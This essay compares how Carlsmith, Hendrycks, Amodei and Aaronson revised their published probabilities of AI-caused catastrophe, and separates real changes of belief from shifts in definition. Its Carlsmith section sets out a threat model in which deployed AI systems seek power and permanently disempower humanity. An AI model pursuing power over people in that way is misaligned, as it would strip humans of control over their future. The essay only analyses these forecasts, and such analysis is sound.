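Joseph Carlsmith set out his estimate in far more detail than most people do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain from having power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. His argument has six premises, and he estimated the probability of each one assuming that all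 the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
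| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

His reasons suggest what kind of news might change each number. He gave premise 3 only 40% partly because developers might remove much of the problem by penalising power-seeking during training. He expected some alarming failures before any that cost a trillion dollars, so premise 4 requires people to have responded inadequately to the earlier ones. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he thought damage on that scale was still far from the loss of all human power in premise 5.

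A power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe without satisfying every premise. For example, somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith thought he would probably add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which brings his 2021 total to 6 or 7%. In notes added to the report in May 2022, he put his estimate above 10%.

| Date | Words used | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
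|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | "existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI" | Humanity permanently loses power to AI, with all six premises true | By 2070 | None | About 5% |
| April 2021 | The same, plus scenarios that "don't strictly fit" the premises | Humanity permanently loses power to AI by any power-seeking route | By 2070 | None | About 6–7% |
| May 2022 | "existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI" | Apparently any power-seeking route | By 2070 | None | Over 10% |

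The date is the same in both years, and the event is nearly the same. In one of the 2022 notes, he called the new figure his "overall probability" of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which seems to include cases outside the six premises. If so, we should compare it with his 6–7%, and the rise is at least 3 or 4 points rather than 5.

The change is small for an estimate as unsteady as his. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high numbers for all the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. If he had just said "10%" to an interviewer in 2022, we couldn't have ruled out that his mood explained the difference. But he wrote that his estimate "has gone up" since he published the report, and he was referring to an event he had defined at length, so we can tell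 that he revised his estimate.

#### Could timing alone explain it?

He didn't say in the notes which premises he had changed. He wrote that his "probability estimates" had shifted, and the plural suggests he changed more than one premise.

Only premise 1 is purely about timing. If he had become certain that somebody could build these systems by 2070, and had changed nothing else, the product would have risen to 0.051 / 0.65, or 7.9%. Adding the extra point or two for cases outside the premises brings the total to 9 or 10%, or up to 11% if those cases became more likely in the same proportion. So a change in premise 1 could account for the new figure only if he went from 65% to near certainty in thirteen months, and then only under the most generous of these assumptions.

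Timing can also affect the later premises, since systems that arrive earlier have longer to gain power before 2070. If he raised premise 1 to 90% and premise 5 from 40% to 57%, the product would be about 10%, and the extra years might explain the whole change in premise 5. We can't rule out this kind of explanation, although nothing in the notes supports it.

He may have changed his mind only slightly about each premise. If he raised his probabilities for the first five premises to 75%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50%, none by more than 10 points, his estimate would double to 10.6%.

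Carlsmith may also have come to trust his method less. When he circulated a draft of the report, one critic told him that 95% confidence in avoiding this catastrophe was far too high, and suspected that multiplying so many steps had made it look improbable. Carlsmith took the objection seriously and said 5% might be too low. He had tried to check for this bias by regrouping the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He admitted that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. If he later relied more on an overall judgement and less on the multiplication, his figure could have risen with the premises almost unchanged. This would still be a revision, because he would believe the same event was more likely.

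A year after the notes, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut scepticism about doom, a change that had little to do with timing. When someone first mentioned AI risk to him at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the arguments strong but couldn't feel that the danger was real. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he asked a passing colleague how he should picture AI killing everyone, and the colleague said "whirling knives". At the time he thought his lack of fear might be evidence that he should be more sceptical of the arguments. He later gave it less weight partly because people are bad at feeling the reality of things they have never seen, as young men going off to their first war often are.

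This would raise his probabilities for several premises at once, even without new evidence about when AI will arrive. But he doesn't connect the change to the 2022 figure, and some of it may have come later.

### Hendrycks: from about 20% to over 80%

In a 2023 statement quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Dan Hendrycks put his p(doom) above 80% and added that it "has been lower in the past".

| Date | Words used | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
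|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, as he recalled it in 2023 | "Two years ago it was ~20%" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 20% |
| 2023 | "my p(doom) > 80%" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Over 80% |

Neither figure comes with a stated outcome or date. The website If Anyone Builds It introduces its collection of quotations by defining p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", but that definition is meant to cover many people's figures, and Hendrycks may have meant something narrower or wider. He also signed a 2023 statement calling for the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", which is good evidence that he worried about extinction but doesn't show that his 80% referred only to extinction.

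Hendrycks's rise from 20% to 80% doesn't by itself show that his beliefs changed, because a big enough change of definition could account for nearly all of it. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 10% to extinction by 2050 and, at the same time, 60% to doom of any kind. The odds of those two answers differ by a factor of 13.5, compared with a factor of 16 between 20% and 80%.

But he compared the two numbers himself instead of leaving readers to compare figures from separate interviews, and he treated them as earlier and later values of one quantity. If his beliefs hadn't changed, then in 2021 he must already have given more than 80% to the outcome he called doom in 2023, and forgotten this when he wrote that his estimate used to be lower. It is much more likely that he had become more worried, so the comparison shows at least the direction in which his beliefs changed.

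His recollection is weaker evidence of how far he moved, partly because memory can exaggerate a change. He may have remembered a number he used to give, based on what he meant by doom at the time, or he may have applied his 2023 definition to how worried he had been two years before. Suppose that in 2021 he gave 20% to extinction and 40% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that by 2023 he counted both as doom and gave them 80%. If he was remembering the 20%, his statement would suggest a rise of 60 points, but his probability for those same outcomes would have risen by 40.

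#### What he may have changed his mind about

Even if the rise was as large as he remembered, we don't know which belief changed. If his figures covered a period such as the years to 2050, he might always have thought that AGI would be extremely dangerous, but at first doubted that it would arrive by then. If he put the risk given AGI at a little over 80% throughout, he would have given both figures if his estimated chance of AGI in that period rose from 25% to near certainty.

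If he meant doom at any time, an earlier arrival matters less, and he probably changed his mind about the danger or about how people would respond to it. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures partly because someone who gives a high one may think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or may think it could but won't.

A change in how well someone expects governments and companies to respond could by itself move their p(doom) from 20% to 80%. Suppose a researcher gives doom a 5% chance if they respond well and a 95% chance if they don't. Her overall figure is 20% if she thinks the chance of a good response is five in six, and 80% if she later thinks it is one in six. Her view of the technology hasn't changed, so a new technical result on how to control AI might do little to reassure her, while a treaty might bring her figure most of the way back down. Hendrycks could have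 said over 80% for the same reason, or because he had come to think that the technical problem was much harder.

Online lists still showed his 2023 figure in late 2026, although he had said that his estimate could quadruple in two years.

### Amodei: from 10–25% to 25%

Dario Amodei's two figures look almost the same. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. He included both failures of the AI itself and misuse by people and states. Liron Shapira posted the range on Twitter that month as Amodei's "P(doom)", and it has mostly circulated under that label, without his description. Two years later, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

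| Date | Words used | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation (paraphrase) | A disaster on the scale of civilisation; extinction not specified | Not stated | Not stated | 10–25% |
| September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 25% |

It would be easy to conclude that his view was stable. But an outcome this loose can hold very different beliefs. Suppose another executive, Nina, has the following estimates:

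| Outcome | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads to everyone's death | 4% | 12% |
| People survive but permanently lose control | 6% | 8% |
| A terrible disaster from which civilisation recovers | 15% | 5% |
| **Total** | **25%** | **25%** |

If an interviewer asks Nina how likely things are to go really badly, she can say 25% both times. Her estimate for extinction has tripled, and her estimate for an outcome humanity could never undo has doubled from 10% to 20%. Her total is unchanged because she now thinks disasters that people could recover from are less likely.

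In 2023 Nina might also have said "10 to 25%" if she wanted one answer that covered both the permanent outcomes alone and all three outcomes together.

Amodei's range could have come about that way, or it could have expressed uncertainty about one event. If it was about one event, his best guess might have been near the middle, about 17.5%, and his later answer of 25% would be a rise of 7.5 points. That rise would increase his odds by a little more than half, which is less than the difference between Christiano's answers on two ordinary days. If the upper end was instead his figure for the widest definition of catastrophe, he may have given the same answer to the same broad question twice.

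Comparing the two events logically doesn't help either, so we can't tell from his record whether his belief changed. "Really, really badly" sounds wider than a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, since it might include a more limited result such as mass unemployment under an authoritarian government. If it is wider, a figure at the top of the old range doesn't show whether his belief changed. If he meant something narrower in 2025, such as human extinction, his belief in that outcome has risen by anything from nothing to 15 points or more, depending on where in the range he started.

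Matching figures are good evidence of a stable belief only if the question was too specific for its meaning to change much. An example would be if Amodei had said 25% in both years for "AI systems kill every human before 2100". He may also have been repeating a number that people already associated with him.

In September 2026, an Axios article about extinction listed Amodei's 25% after Evan Hubinger's and Geoffrey Hinton's estimates for human extinction, which gave his figure a more definite meaning. The figure was a year old by then, so it shouldn't count as a third estimate from him.

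### Aaronson: from 2% to 5–50%

Before the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given a p(doom), many people believed that his was 2%. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for learning the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

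This statement describes what he wants, not what he expects. Someone could accept a risk of up to 2% and believe the real risk was one in a million, or 50%. One commenter on Aaronson's post correctly compared this limit with a forecast. The commenter thought nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below 30%, and so found it inconsistent for someone who would accept only 2% to support going ahead. Other readers took the 2% as his forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the risk was so low.

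Aaronson replied the following month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he pointed out that he had never given 2% as a probability of doom, and then gave about 2% as the answer to a different question. He returned to the subject that December in *On being wrong about AI*. In a video interview in October 2026, he gave a range of 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom.

| Date | Words used | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
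|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | "Faust parameter" | The risk of existential catastrophe he would accept | None | In exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions | Up to 2%; not a forecast |
| March 2023 | The AI race plays "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity" | Extinction | None | None | About 2% |
| December 2023 | "paperclip-maximizer-like scenario" | AI with an alien goal destroys humanity | None | None | About 2%, as he recalled it |
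| December 2023 | AI is "causally involved in one way or another" | Existential catastrophe | None | None | "Much higher" |
| October 2026 | Humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role | Depends on the definition of doom | Not stated | Not stated | 5–50% |

The 2% and the 5–50% seem to be estimates of different things. In his December 2023 post, he gave 2% to the classic story in which a superintelligent AI pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and kills everyone on the way. In the same paragraph he gave a much higher probability to existential catastrophes in which AI is only one of the causes, and his 2026 range seems to cover this wider category. Without the 2023 post as a bridging statement, a list of the two figures would suggest that he had become 2.5 to 25 times as worried.

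Aaronson had said much the same in March 2023. Even before AI became a concern, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He also expected AI to be part of any such catastrophe, since people would be using it for everything. If he would have put the total at 30% then, his answer for catastrophes involving AI would also have been close to 30%. That is well within the range he gave in 2026, so the two statements don't show that he revised his estimate.

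#### What AI has to do with it

Aaronson's range is wide because he thinks the cause of a catastrophe may be unclear even afterward. He asks whether AI has already brought down American democracy. One could argue that Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, but there were many other factors, and most people wouldn't call the algorithm the main one. He expects that the end of civilisation would be just as hard to attribute. In his December post he imagines the internet on humanity's last day, full of articles arguing about whether to blame capitalism and whether a president or an AI adviser decided to launch the missiles.

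If someone counts any catastrophe that involves AI, their p(doom) can also rise when the world is no more dangerous. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 20% and expects AI to be involved in half of the cases, so her p(doom) is 10%. A few years later, governments use AI in every ministry and army. She now expects AI to be involved in nearly all catastrophes, so her p(doom) rises to almost 20%, although the total risk is the same. Aaronson thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, but p(doom) of any kind leaves out the chance of saving it.

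#### How firm the 2% was

Aaronson's account of how he got his 2% is partly a joke. He took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends in the rationalist community might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might, so that both groups would "sneer at me equally":

√(0.50 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

Taken literally, his account means that the number doesn't reflect his own view at all. It would rise to 7% if his other friends moved from 0.1% to 1%, even if he had learned nothing about AI. He may well have chosen 2% first and found the formula afterward, since people already associated that number with him.

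He also changed the question slightly in retrospect. In March he had asked about the race to build generative AI playing a central part in human extinction, which could include a nuclear war that the race provoked. In December he remembered giving 2% to the paperclip scenario, which is narrower. This change happened within nine months, even though he had written the original down on his own blog.

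The lower end of his 2026 range might still reflect a change in belief. If 5% is his figure for the strictest definition of doom, and that definition is the paperclip scenario, his estimate for it has risen from 2% to 5%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.6, a smaller factor than the one between the highest and lowest answers Christiano said he might give on different days. But the 5% may refer to something broader, such as AI being the main cause of human extinction, and he might still give the paperclip scenario 2%.

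Aaronson has clearly changed his mind about how soon AI might reach human level. In a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said that for all he knew it could take thousands of years. In 2023 he wrote that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance of AI transforming civilisation within a decade, and that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, when he saw that a revolution in generative AI was coming. But he changed his mind before he gave any of his figures for doom, so the change can't explain why they differ.
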